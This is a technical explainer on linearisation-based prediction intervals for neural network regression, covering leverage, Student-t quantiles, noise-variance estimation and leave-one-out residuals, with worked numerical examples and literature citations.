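# Linearisation-based prediction intervals for neural network regression

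## Prediction intervals in linear regression

A prediction interval is a range of values built to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. Linear regression has a textbook formula for this interval, which is exact when the noise is independent and normally distributed with constant variance. Neural networks have no exact equivalent. One family of methods approximates a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, near their trained values, and then applies the linear regression formula. The formula is easiest to understand in linear regression itself, where each part has a plain meaning and a short proof.

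Regression means predicting a number y from a set of inputs x. The usual assumption is that y equals a true mean output, which depends on x, plus random noise that averages to zero. Dybowski and Roberts (2001) explain in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that a network trained to minimise the sum of squared errors estimates this mean. The estimate equals the true mean only in the limit of infinite data and a fully flexible network. The user therefore gets one number per input, with no indication of how far the next observation may be from it. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe most networks as still designed and trained to give only point estimates.

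The range around a forecast affects how a user can act on it. The lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *STATS 413* give the example of a clothing retailer forecasting sales at a new shop. A forecast of 600 with a range of 580 to 620 is very different from one with a range of 400 to 800. Dybowski and Roberts, who had doctors in mind, noted that two literature surveys from 1995 found no medical neural networks whose predictions came with any measure of confidence.

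### What the intervals promise

A confidence interval is a range built to contain the true mean output at an input. It is narrower than a prediction interval because it leaves out the noise of a new observation, and people often confuse the two. The lecture notes *Geometric Multiple Regression* point out that a 95% confidence interval for the mean usually contains far fewer than 95% of individual observations, because observations scatter around the mean. A confidence interval suits a physicist who measures a fixed law through noisy instruments, but the retailer will open one shop and see one sales figure, and so needs a prediction interval.

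Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains what it was built to contain. For a confidence interval, Dybowski and Roberts imagine drawing endlessly many data sets of the same size from the same population. Each data set gives its own fit and its own interval, and 95% of these intervals contain the true mean, which is fixed. For a prediction interval, each repetition also draws a new observation. The probability describes the whole procedure of collecting data, fitting the model, building the interval and observing, rather than any single interval.

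Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 9* (2015) demonstrates a practical consequence of this by simulation. The code draws 42 points around a straight line, fits a line to them, builds a 95% prediction interval at one input and checks whether it contains a new observation. It does this a thousand times, with a new data set and a new fit each time, then repeats the exercise with one fit kept fixed. With the fixed fit, coverage settles close to 95% but not exactly on it, above for some fits and below for others. Collecting more new observations does not correct this, because the error is in the fit, but a larger training set brings the coverage of a single fit closer to 95%.

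Confidence intervals can behave much more oddly on a single data set. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, give an example with a line through the origin, y = ax plus noise. Suppose a procedure produces perfect 95% confidence intervals for the slope a. Multiplying the ends of the interval by x gives a confidence interval for the mean output at x. At every x except 0, where the mean is known to be 0, this interval contains the true mean if and only if the interval for a contains the true slope. Somebody who counted hits across nonzero inputs on one data set would therefore find either 100% or 0%. Sluijterman and colleagues propose keeping the inputs fixed, simulating new outputs from a known function with known noise, and refitting the model. They repeat this a hundred times and count hits separately at each input.

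### Least squares and leverage

Linear regression assumes that the true mean output is a weighted sum of q input quantities, one of which is usually the constant 1 so that the model has an intercept. If g is the vector of these quantities at a given input and w₀ is the vector of unknown true weights, the true mean is gᵀw₀. The letter g is used because this vector is the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the weights. Stacking the N training vectors as rows gives the N-by-q Jacobian J. The noise values, one per data point, form a vector ε and are assumed to be independent and normally distributed with the same variance σ².

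Least squares picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed outputs y and the fitted outputs Jw. Setting the derivative to zero gives, with M = JᵀJ,

w = M⁻¹Jᵀy = w₀ + M⁻¹Jᵀε.

Substituting Jw₀ + ε for y gives the second form, which shows that the error in the weights is a fixed linear combination of the noise values. The error therefore averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. Its covariance is M⁻¹Jᵀ(σ²I)JM⁻¹, which simplifies to σ²M⁻¹. If the noise is normal, so is w. For these results to hold, M must be invertible, which it is as long as no column of J is a linear combination of the others.

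At a new input with vector g the model predicts gᵀw, and the variance of that prediction over repeated data sets is σ²h, where

h = gᵀM⁻¹g.

The number h is the leverage of the input. It says how strongly uncertainty in the weights affects the output there, and it depends only on where the inputs lie; the observed outputs play no part in it. For a straight line the leverage works out to

h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

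where x̄ is the average training input. It is smallest, at 1/N, in the middle of the data, and grows with the square of the distance from the middle. At a training point the leverage has a second reading, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 22* (2015) lists beside the first: it is the amount by which the fitted value moves when the observed output at that point moves by one unit. Leverages over the training set always add up to q, so the average is q/N.

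The noise variance σ² remains unknown, and the obvious estimate, the average squared residual, is too small. The fit has bent itself towards the data, noise included. Least squares forces the vector of residuals to be perpendicular to each of the q columns of J, which amounts to q linear constraints, so the residuals can vary freely in only N − q directions. These are the degrees of freedom: data points minus fitted parameters. The expected sum of squared residuals is σ²(N − q), and dividing by N − q therefore gives an unbiased estimate,

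s² = (sum of squared residuals) / (N − q).

### Where the t-distribution comes from

The prediction error at the new input is y − gᵀw, where y is now the new observation. It combines the observation's noise, which has variance σ², with the prediction's deviation from the true mean due to error in the estimated weights, which has variance σ²h. The new noise did not affect the fit, so the two parts are independent and their variances add to σ²(1 + h). Both parts are normal with mean zero, so dividing the prediction error by σ√(1 + h) gives a standard normal variable.

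In practice σ is unknown, and replacing it with s changes the distribution because s also varies between data sets. Student's t-distribution accounts for this variation. It is the distribution of Z/√(V/k), where Z is a standard normal variable and V is an independent chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal variables. Two facts are needed for the t-distribution to apply here.

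The sum of squared residuals divided by σ² must follow a chi-square distribution, and s² must be independent of the prediction error. The first condition holds, with N − q degrees of freedom, because the residual vector is the projection of the noise onto the N − q directions perpendicular to the columns of J, and normal noise has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular directions. The second condition is less obvious. It holds because the fitted weights depend only on the part of the noise within the span of the columns of J, while the residuals contain only the part perpendicular to it, and for normal noise these parts are independent. Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, derive both facts from the geometry of this projection, using a standard theorem of Fisher and Cochran.

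Put together, σ cancels, and

(y − gᵀw) / (s√(1 + h))

follows a t-distribution with N − q degrees of freedom. There is no approximation in this and no appeal to large N. Let t be the value that such a variable stays within, on either side of zero, with the chosen probability. Rearranging gives the prediction interval

gᵀw ± t · s · √(1 + h).

The same argument applied to the error in the mean alone gives the confidence interval

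gᵀw ± t · s · √h.

The extra 1 under the root accounts for the noise in the new observation, and in most applications it dominates. The Michigan retailer has data on 64 shops and predicts sales per square foot from local income and the number of competitors, so q is 3 including the intercept, and 61 degrees of freedom remain. For a site with three competitors and a median income of $75,000, the forecast is 578, with a 95% prediction interval from 441 to 715. The estimate s is 67.4. These figures imply a leverage of about 0.034, which would put the confidence interval for the mean at roughly 578 ± 25. Uncertainty about the weights adds less than 2% to the width of the prediction interval.

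As N grows with the number of weights fixed, leverage at a given input falls towards zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a point, while the prediction interval approaches a width determined by the noise alone. The t-value also falls towards the normal value. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* lists 2.048 for 95% and 2.763 for 99% at 28 degrees of freedom, compared with 1.960 and 2.576 for the normal distribution.

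The prediction interval depends more on normal noise than the confidence interval does. If the noise has finite variance but is not normal, the fitted weights still become approximately normal as N grows, by the central limit theorem, so the confidence interval remains approximately valid. A larger N does not correct the prediction interval in this way, because the interval has to contain one new observation, whose noise is a single draw and remains non-normal. The prediction interval also relies on equal variance, because the estimate s² pools residuals from all over the input space. The University of Michigan notes stress that this pooling is legitimate only if the scatter is the same everywhere.

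### A correct method on an unlucky data set

Rivals and Personnaz simulate a case in which every assumption holds. They generate 30 points from a line with intercept 1 and slope 1, with inputs spread uniformly between −3 and 3 and normal noise of variance 0.5, and fit a straight line. The two fitted weights leave 28 degrees of freedom, so the t-value for a 99% interval is 2.76. The fit gives s² = 0.29, little more than half the true noise variance. Because the estimator is unbiased and the model is correct, the discrepancy comes entirely from the particular noise values in those 30 points.

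Rivals and Personnaz draw the confidence interval for the mean, but the widths of both this interval and the prediction interval are proportional to s, so both are 24% narrower than they would be with the true σ. Near the middle of the data, a nominal 99% prediction interval from this fit would contain about 97% of new observations if the fitted line coincided with the true one, and somewhat fewer otherwise. Its miss rate would therefore be at least three times the nominal 1%.

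In theory, 28s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with 28 degrees of freedom. Here it equals 28 × 0.29 / 0.5 = 16.24. The *Chi Square Table* (2016) gives 15.31 as the lower 2.5% point of that distribution and 16.93 as the lower 5% point, so between 2.5% and 5% of data sets would give an estimate at least this low. Such estimates are uncommon, but anyone who fits models regularly will encounter them. Even a typical estimate is not very accurate, because with 28 degrees of freedom the standard deviation of s² is about 27% of σ².

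The t-value allows for this variation, which is why it is 2.76 and not 2.58, but the allowance is the same for every data set. It makes up for low values of s² on average over all possible data sets, and it is too small for the one where s² is 0.29. The user cannot tell from the fit alone that this value of s² is low.

### When the model is a network

The derivation relied on the output being linear in the weights. Linearity gave a closed formula for w, made the error in w a linear combination of the noise, and split the noise cleanly into a part that moves the fit and a part that remains in the residuals. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so the gradient g at an input depends on the weights, and the outputs the network can produce on the training inputs form a curved surface rather than the flat one of linear regression.

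Rivals and Personnaz replace the curved surface with the flat one tangent to it at the true weights, so that the linear argument applies. The fitted weights are again normal, the residuals give a chi-square distribution, and the two are independent, but these results now hold only approximately and for large N, and the estimate s² is unbiased only in the limit. Because the true weights are unknown, J and g have to be computed at the fitted weights. If N is too small, the fitted weights may be far from the true ones, and the derivatives computed there may be poor approximations to those at the true weights.

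## From the network's gradient to an interval

Let f(x, w) be the output of a network with weights w at input x. Suppose that some set of weights w₀ makes this output equal to the true mean at every input. With enough data, training should give weights close to w₀, where the output is approximately linear in the weights. The derivation for linear regression can then be repeated step by step, with the gradients of f with respect to w in place of the inputs.

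### From noise in the data to error in the weights

For weights w close to w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + gᵀ(w − w₀),

where g holds the derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight, taken at w₀. Each entry of g is the rate at which the output at x rises when one weight increases and the others stay put. Stacking the gradients at the N training inputs as the rows of J gives the same approximation for the whole training set,

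f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + J(w − w₀),

where f(w) now stands for the list of N training outputs. The observations are y = f(w₀) + ε. When both expressions go into the sum of squared errors, f(w₀) cancels:

‖y − f(w)‖² ≈ ‖ε − J(w − w₀)‖².

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear least-squares problem in which the noise values play the part of the data and the weight error is the unknown. Training therefore moves the weights away from w₀ in whatever way best reproduces the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives M(w − w₀) ≈ Jᵀε, and so

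w − w₀ ≈ M⁻¹Jᵀε.

Rivals and Personnaz derive this expression in an appendix by the same substitution. We cannot evaluate it for a real data set, because ε and w₀ are unknown, but it determines the distribution of the weight error, which has mean zero and, as in linear regression, covariance σ²M⁻¹. The diagonal entries of that matrix are the variances of the individual weights. The off-diagonal entries, which matter a great deal, are the covariances between the errors in different weights.

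### From the weights to the output

Errors in the weights are of interest here only for what they do to the output. Applying the expansion once more, at the new input,

f(x, w) − f(x, w₀) ≈ gᵀ(w − w₀) ≈ gᵀM⁻¹Jᵀε.

The error in the output is thus a weighted sum of the N training noise values, with coefficients JM⁻¹g. Since the noise values are independent and have equal variance σ², the error's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. The squared coefficients sum to gᵀM⁻¹JᵀJM⁻¹g, which simplifies to the leverage h = gᵀM⁻¹g.

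Leverage can be low at x because the output there barely responds to changes in the weights, so that g is small. It can also be low when the output responds strongly, but only to combinations of weights that the training data determine well.

As in linear regression, the new observation's own noise brings the variance of the prediction error to σ²(1 + h).

With the derivatives taken at the fitted weights, and s² in place of σ², the prediction interval is

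f(x, w) ± t(N − q) · s · √(1 + gᵀM⁻¹g),

where t(N − q) is the Student-t value for the chosen probability. Without the 1 under the root it is the confidence interval. The t-value allows for error in s², as before, but not for errors in J and g, which in linear regression were known exactly.

### The tangent plane

The algebra has a geometric interpretation in a space with one axis for each training case, where a single point represents all N observed outputs. As the weights vary, the network's training outputs trace out a curved surface of q dimensions in this space. The true means form one point on the surface, and noise moves the observations away from that point. The least-squares fit is the point on the surface nearest to the observations.

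Rivals and Personnaz use the plane tangent to this surface at the true means. The matrix P = JM⁻¹Jᵀ projects the observed outputs perpendicularly onto the plane, giving the point on the plane nearest to them. The component of the noise along the plane, Pε, shifts the fit, and the rest remains as residuals. If the surface bends noticeably between the true means and the fit, the nearest point on the plane differs from the nearest point on the surface, and the distance between them is the error of the linear approximation.

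The diagonal entries of P are the leverages of the training inputs, and their sum is again q, the dimension of the plane. Rivals and Personnaz note that the estimated variance of the output, averaged over the training set, is therefore s²q/N whatever the data look like. This average does not show where the network is reliable, which is why h is computed for each input.

### Computing the interval

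Backpropagation, the routine used in training to compute derivatives, also supplies J and g. The interval requires derivatives of the network's output for each input separately, whereas training uses derivatives of the error summed over many cases, which are all zero at the minimum. A backward pass from the output for each training input gives one row of J. The user then forms M, inverts it once and computes s² from the residuals. Each new input requires a forward pass for the prediction, a backward pass for g and a multiplication by the stored inverse, but no retraining.

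Zhan and Kitchin, in *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning and nonlinear least squares regression models*, compute the derivatives by automatic differentiation, in which software works them out from the model's code. For a model with 861 parameters and 1,900 training points, obtaining the inverse matrix took about five minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. They also illustrate leverage with a network that has one input, four hidden units and 13 weights, fitted to noisy points from a standard curve for the energy between two atoms. The confidence band widened beyond both ends of one training set and inside a gap in the middle of another.

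Zhan and Kitchin replace M in the formula above with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. For half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian equals M minus the sum, over the training inputs, of each residual times the second derivatives of the output at that input. Rivals and Personnaz show that these extra terms average to zero at the true weights, so M is the Hessian's expected value there, and maximum likelihood with normal noise leads to the same covariance σ²M⁻¹. M needs only first derivatives and takes less computation. The Hessian of the full sum of squares is roughly 2M, so anyone who uses it has to account for the factor of two.

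### Six points and two weights

A network with one hidden unit and no bias terms is small enough to work through by hand. Its output is a·tanh(bx), where a is the level that the curve approaches on the right and b controls how fast it gets there. Suppose that training on six observations, at x = ±0.5, ±1 and ±2, gives a = 2 and b = 1 with a residual sum of squares of 0.16. The gradient at x is

g = (tanh(bx), a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx))),

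which comes to (0.462, 0.786) at x = 0.5, (0.762, 0.840) at x = 1 and (0.964, 0.283) at x = 2. At the negative inputs both entries change sign. M contains only products of two entries, so each negative input contributes exactly as much as its positive twin, and

M = [3.446, 2.551; 2.551, 2.808].

The determinant is 3.446 × 2.808 − 2.551² = 3.167, and the inverse is

M⁻¹ = [0.887, −0.806; −0.806, 1.088].

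Six observations and two weights leave four degrees of freedom, so s² = 0.16/4 = 0.04 and s = 0.2. The standard errors, s times the square root of each diagonal entry, are 0.19 for a and 0.21 for b. The errors in a and b have a correlation of −0.82 because a curve that climbs too steeply can still pass near the six points if it levels off too low.

At x = 1 the leverage is

h = 0.887 × 0.762² − 2 × 0.806 × 0.762 × 0.840 + 1.088 × 0.840² = 0.514 − 1.031 + 0.768 = 0.251.

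Without the middle term, which comes from the correlation, it would be 1.28, about five times as large. The data leave each weight rather uncertain and still determine the output at x = 1 fairly well. With four degrees of freedom the t-value for 95% is 2.776, so the half-width of the prediction interval is 2.776 × 0.2 × √1.251 = 0.621, and the interval runs from 0.90 to 2.14. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

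| x | Prediction | Leverage h | Half-width, 95% confidence interval | Half-width, 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.555 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.277 | 0.292 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 1.523 | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 1.928 | 0.472 | 0.381 | 0.674 |
| 3 | 1.990 | 0.787 | 0.492 | 0.742 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 0.887 | 0.523 | 0.763 |

The leverages at 0.5, 1 and 2 add up to 1.000, and the three negative inputs double that to 2, the number of weights. Checking this total can reveal slips in forming or inverting M, but not mistakes in the derivatives, because the total is the same for any matrix J of this size with independent columns, whether or not its entries are right.

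At x = 0 the confidence interval has zero width. Every curve in the family passes through the origin, so the data don't affect the fitted value there, and the interval is only as trustworthy as the choice of family. Between x = 3 and x = 10 the prediction interval hardly widens, because the curve is flat there and the output no longer responds to b.

### Early versions

The formula predates its use on neural networks. In *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets*, Weihs and Jastrow (2020) state it for any nonlinear model with additive noise. They credit a 1980 paper by Bianchi and Calzolari on forecast errors in econometric models, along with Hwang and Ding's later work on networks.

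In 1990, Denker and leCun of AT&T Bell Laboratories described an early network version in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, with handwritten digit recognition as the application. They put a normal distribution over the weights, centred on the fitted values, with a spread taken from the second derivatives of the training loss. They then used the gradient of the output to convert this distribution into an error bar. The error bar is a confidence interval because it leaves out the noise of a new observation, and it does not use a t-value. Its scale depends on a factor for overall trust in the data, which they admit is harder to measure than they would like.

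Denker and leCun's formula also uses only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, so it ignores the correlations between weights. In the tanh example, with M used in place of that matrix, keeping only the diagonal changes the leverage from 0.251 to 0.420 at x = 1 and from 0.887 to 0.290 at x = 10. The output therefore looks too uncertain among the data and too certain far from them. The six training leverages still add up to 2, so checking their sum does not reveal the problem.

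Chryssolouris, Lee and Ramsey (1996), in *Confidence interval prediction for neural network models*, had models of physical systems in mind and assumed normally distributed error. Dadhe, Gesthuisen and Engell, in *Estimating the Prediction Uncertainty of Dynamic Neural Network Process Models*, describe the method as based on linearising the network. Chryssolouris and colleagues call the result a confidence interval, but they motivate it by the effect of uncontrollable and unobservable quantities on a system's output. A prediction interval accounts for that effect in a new observation, so the name alone does not settle which kind of interval theirs is.

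Hwang and Ding gave both confidence and prediction intervals in *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks* (1997), and Allende, Moraga and Salas restate the result in *Artificial Neural Networks in Time Series Forecasting* (2002). The confidence interval requires independent noise with equal variance, and the prediction interval also requires the new observation's noise to be normal. The coverage of each interval approaches the nominal value as N grows.

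Standard theory for nonlinear models requires the error to have a unique global minimum, but networks with hidden units always have several, as Sarle (2002) points out in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*. For instance, the output stays the same if two hidden units are swapped, or if the weights into and out of a tanh unit change sign. In the example above, a = −2 and b = −1 give the same curve as a = 2 and b = 1, so a standard confidence interval for a on its own makes little sense. The intervals for the output are the same at both solutions, because changing the sign of every gradient leaves M and the leverages unchanged. Hwang and Ding proved more generally that intervals for the output remain valid under symmetries of this kind, provided that the network has no superfluous hidden units.

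Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth, S-shaped hidden units. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this excludes several widely used kinds of network, including deep networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues use a normal value instead of the t-value in the interval. This makes little difference when N − q is large, but in the six-point example it would cut the half-width at x = 1 from 0.621 to 0.438.

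Allende and colleagues tried the Hwang–Ding interval on monthly totals of airline passengers. They trained a network with one hidden unit and six weights on data from 1949 to 1959, then forecast each month of 1960 one step ahead. Their 95% intervals contain nine of the twelve totals, assuming the September forecast is 498, as printed in their 90% column, and not 598, as printed in their 95% column. If coverage were truly 95% and the months were independent, the intervals would contain nine or fewer totals about 2% of the time. Twelve forecasts are not much evidence. The inputs are also past values of the series, but Hwang and Ding's conditions require inputs drawn independently of one another.

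The printed widths also suggest an error in the t-value. Each 95% half-width is 1.259 times the 90% half-width for the same month. This is the ratio of t-values for six degrees of freedom, which is the number of weights in the network. The fit leaves 113 degrees of freedom, for which the ratio is about 1.195. In the second series, the network has eight weights and the ratio is the one for eight degrees of freedom. With the correct t-value, the airline intervals would be about 19% narrower but would still contain the same nine months.

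### What the derivation assumed

Each step above relied on something that a real network may not satisfy.

1. The network family contains the true function. Without a w₀ that reproduces the true mean, the difference between y and f(w₀) is no longer pure noise, and the residuals mix noise with the network's systematic error.

2. The noise is independent from case to case, has the same variance everywhere and is normal. Independence and equal variance reduced the weight covariance to σ²M⁻¹. The t-distribution and the noise of the new observation both called for normality.

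3. Training reached a global minimum of the squared error. Rivals and Personnaz train repeatedly from different starting weights and keep the best result, with 5 to 30 runs per data set in one of their simulations. They warn that the risk of getting stuck in a poorer minimum grows with the number of weights and falls with the amount of data. For some true functions, Sarle adds, no global minimum exists at finite weights.

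4. The training cost contained no penalty. Weight decay pulls the solution away from the least-squares weights, so the weight error no longer averages to zero.

5. M has an inverse, which requires every weight to affect the training outputs in a way that the other weights cannot imitate. In the tanh example a fitted value of a = 0 would break this, because b would then have no effect on anything and M would be singular.

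6. Curvature is small over the range in which the fitted weights are likely to fall. In the six-point example that range is not especially small. Raising b by one standard error should, on the linear approximation, lift the output at x = 1 by 0.175, and lowering b by the same amount should reduce it by 0.175. The actual changes are a rise of 0.149 and a fall of 0.205.

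## The noise variance and the Student-t quantile

The width of a linearised interval is proportional to s, so a 20% error in s makes every interval 20% too wide or too narrow. The divisor in s² is N − q, as in linear regression, because the least-squares fit removes the noise from the residuals in q of the N directions.

For a network this holds only approximately, since its possible training outputs form a curved surface. Rivals and Personnaz warn that when N is too small, s² is biased even if the network family contains the true function. This bias does not occur in linear regression. The estimate improves with more data. In one of their simulations, a network with seven weights fitted to 50 points gives s² = 0.0102, close to the true noise variance of 0.01. Agreement this close is partly luck, since with 43 degrees of freedom the standard deviation of s² is 22% of σ².

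### Dividing by N instead

Maximum likelihood leads to a different divisor. If the noise is normal and RSS stands for the sum of squared residuals, the log-likelihood as a function of σ² is, up to a constant,

−(N/2) log σ² − RSS/(2σ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate RSS/N. On average, this is (N − q)/N times the true variance, because the residuals are measured from the fitted outputs rather than the true means.

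Rivals and Personnaz call the difference minor. It is minor for seven weights and 50 points, because the fraction is 0.86 and the interval is 7% too narrow. With 40 weights and 50 points, the fraction is 0.2 and the interval has about 45% of its proper width. If the normal value of 1.96 were also used, a nominal 95% interval would contain about 60% of new observations, even if the linear approximation were perfect. Dybowski and Roberts report that Robert Tibshirani used this divisor for networks in a 1996 paper, and they warn that maximum-likelihood variances generally make prediction intervals too short.

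In a simulation, Rivals and Personnaz drew 30 points from a curve with a peak at the left edge of the input range and decaying ripples to its right, added noise of variance 0.010, and fitted networks of increasing size. They report the mean squared residual, which is the variance estimate with divisor N. Multiplying it by N/(N − q) gives s².

| Hidden units | Weights q | Estimate with divisor N | Estimate with divisor N − q |
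|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.0071 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.0050 | 0.011 |

A network with one hidden unit cannot fit the curve, so both estimates in the first row include its systematic error. As the network grows from two units to five, the estimate with divisor N falls by more than half, while s² stays between 0.011 and 0.014. These results come from a single data set, and the last row may be unreliable because the Jacobian of the five-unit network is so close to singular that the data probably determine fewer than 16 weights.

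### What the t-value corrects

The t-value widens the interval to account for variation in s² between data sets. The last column below gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses 1.96 instead of the t-value.

| Degrees of freedom | t-value for 95% | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.776 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.228 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.042 | 94% |
| 60 | 2.000 | 94.5% |
| Infinite | 1.960 | 95% |

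Using the Student-t quantile and counting the degrees of freedom correctly matter mainly when there are fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom. Dybowski and Roberts gave a t-based prediction interval for networks in 2001, but added that nobody yet knew the right number of degrees of freedom. For a linearised network trained to the minimum of the plain squared error, the right number is N − q. Weight decay and early stopping change it because they reduce the effective number of parameters below q.

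The t-value allows only for scatter in s² around σ². Suppose s² is half of σ² on average because of overfitting beyond what q accounts for, which can happen when the user tries many architectures on the same data and keeps the one with the smallest residuals. With 30 degrees of freedom, an interval using 1.96 would then have coverage of about 82%, and using the t-value of 2.042 instead would raise this to about 84%.

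The Student-t quantile cannot correct for bias. If the network is systematically wrong at some input, the interval there has the wrong centre, and its width comes from residuals pooled over all the other inputs. Curvature distorts the distribution of the fitted output, and using the t-value assumes that this distribution is normal.

### How much each term contributes

In the factor √(1 + h), the 1 represents the noise of the new observation and h represents weight uncertainty. With ten data points per weight, the average leverage over the training inputs, q/N, is 0.1. Since √1.1 is 1.049, weight uncertainty makes a typical interval about 5% wider than noise alone would. With 50 points per weight, it makes the interval about 1% wider.

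These figures are slightly too favourable for new inputs. A training input's leverage is low partly because its own row is in J. Removing that row changes a leverage of h to h/(1 − h), which follows from the formulas Tailor and colleagues use for leaving out one data point. At h = 0.1 the leverage rises only to 0.111, but with 40 weights and 50 points the change is large. The average leverage over the training inputs is then 0.8, which suggests that weight uncertainty widens the interval by about a third. For inputs left out of the fit, the average is at least 4, and the interval more than doubles in width.

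The leverage at a particular input can also be far above the average. Rivals and Personnaz model the elasticity of an industrial material with nine weights and 69 examples, so the average leverage is 0.13 and the prediction interval is typically 6% wider than the noise alone would make it. In one corner of the input region, where there are few examples, the standard deviation of the output is larger than that of the noise, so the leverage is above 1 and the interval is at least 41% wider. They conclude that more data should be collected there.

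In ordinary cases, though, an error in s distorts the interval width more than leaving out the leverage does. With 100 points and ten weights, s typically misses σ by 7 or 8% by chance, while weight uncertainty adds only 5% to the width. The leverage shows where the network is less reliable, but the overall width of the intervals depends mainly on the noise estimate.

### Noise that is not normal

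Almost every difficulty so far disappears in the limit of a very large data set, where the fitted output equals the true mean, s equals σ, the t-value is 1.96 and the leverage is zero. The 95% interval is then the true mean plus or minus 1.96σ, and its coverage depends only on the shape of the noise distribution. The following table gives this coverage for three kinds of noise with the same variance.

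| Noise | Nominal 80% | Nominal 95% | Nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Exponential, shifted to average zero (skewed) | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 89% | 96% | 98% |

The intervals are too wide at 80%, and at 99% they miss two to three times as often as they should. The 95% column looks fine, but this is close to a coincidence, and a user who checked coverage only at that level would notice neither problem.

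In the exponential case, all of the misses lie above the interval, at a rate of 5.2% where the user expects 2.5%, and the lowest quarter of the interval never contains an observation. The interval's overall coverage is good, but it would badly serve someone who needs an upper limit on a load or a cost. Dybowski and Roberts mention a worse possibility, noise whose distribution has several peaks, for which it is unclear what a single interval should be.

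One remedy also uses the t-distribution, but for an unrelated purpose. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) applies it to Gaussian processes, another way of fitting curves with error bars. The method measures the kurtosis of the standardised prediction errors, a number that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for heavy tails, and picks the t-distribution with the same kurtosis. A kurtosis of 4 gives 10 degrees of freedom, and a kurtosis of 6 gives 6 degrees of freedom.

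*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) trains a network to output the centre, scale and degrees of freedom of a t-distribution for each input, so the network also learns how heavy the tails are. Training maximises the likelihood of the data under this distribution. The prediction interval is the centre plus or minus the scale times the t-quantile for the predicted degrees of freedom.

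This number of degrees of freedom describes how heavy the tails of the noise are at one input, so it need not grow with the data. It is unrelated to N − q, which describes how precisely the residuals determine σ² and grows without limit as data are added. The interval also has no leverage term, so it leaves out uncertainty about the weights.

In a test on 1,000 points, a tenth of them with extra noise, intervals from this network were 18% narrower on average than those from a network with a normal likelihood. Both sets of intervals contained 95% of the test outputs, against a target of 90%. The gap in width was much larger on other data, but heavy tails may not be the main reason. On a data set of exam performance for 10,000 students, the normal-likelihood network's average interval width was 198 with one hidden layer of eight units and 9 with three hidden layers of 32 units. The data had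 the same noise in both cases, so much of the excess width must come from how the normal-likelihood network trained.

### When the training residuals vanish

Everything above assumes that the residuals still contain some noise. If q equals N and J is invertible, the linearised network can reproduce every training output exactly. The sum of squared residuals and N − q are then both zero, so s² is 0/0. With more than N weights, N − q is negative. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, describe the same breakdown for linear regression when every leverage equals 1 and the residuals contain no information about σ².

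Stopping the fit just short of exactness may avoid this problem, but it can make predictions less accurate. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) study linear regression with more inputs than data points. They prove that when the noise variance σ² is small, any method whose training error is at least a certain constant times σ⁴ predicts less accurately than it could. Since σ⁴ is much smaller than σ² when σ² is small, the best predictors in this setting have training residuals well below the noise level.

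Training the network to output its own variance does not help either. Under a normal likelihood, once the residuals approach zero, training only pushes the variance down. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that variances fitted this way shrink to nearly zero, and that many existing methods performed well after recalibration on data held out from training.

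A held-out observation cannot pull the fit towards itself. Its squared residual averages σ²(1 + h), the variance of a prediction error, plus the square of any bias. This variance is slightly more than σ² because it already includes weight uncertainty. Replacing s² with the average squared held-out residual and then multiplying s by √(1 + h) therefore counts that uncertainty twice.

Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, avoids this by subtracting the estimated uncertainty of the fit. He also avoids permanently holding out data. He trains 25 networks on random resamples of the 50 data points, each omitting about 37% of them, and computes each point's residual from the networks that did not train on it. Intervals meant to contain 68% of new observations contained 65%. Intervals from a simpler procedure, which used training residuals and ignored the uncertainty of the fit,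 contained 58%, and Heskes attributes most of the difference to the choice of residuals. These results come from one synthetic example, and both noise estimates were far from the truth over part of the input range.

**Leave-one-out residuals.** The user could also omit one point, retrain, record the error at that point and repeat this for all N points. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes the resulting errors as typical of the error on a new point, whereas training residuals tend to be too small. Linearisation makes the retraining unnecessary. Omitting point i, with residual r and leverage h, moves the fitted output at that point away from the observation by hr/(1 − h). The leave-one-out residual is therefore

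r + hr/(1 − h) = r/(1 − h).

A point with leverage 0.5 moves the fitted value there halfway towards its observed value, so its residual doubles when the point is left out of the fit. Rivals and Personnaz derive this formula for networks and note that it does not require the network family to contain the true function.

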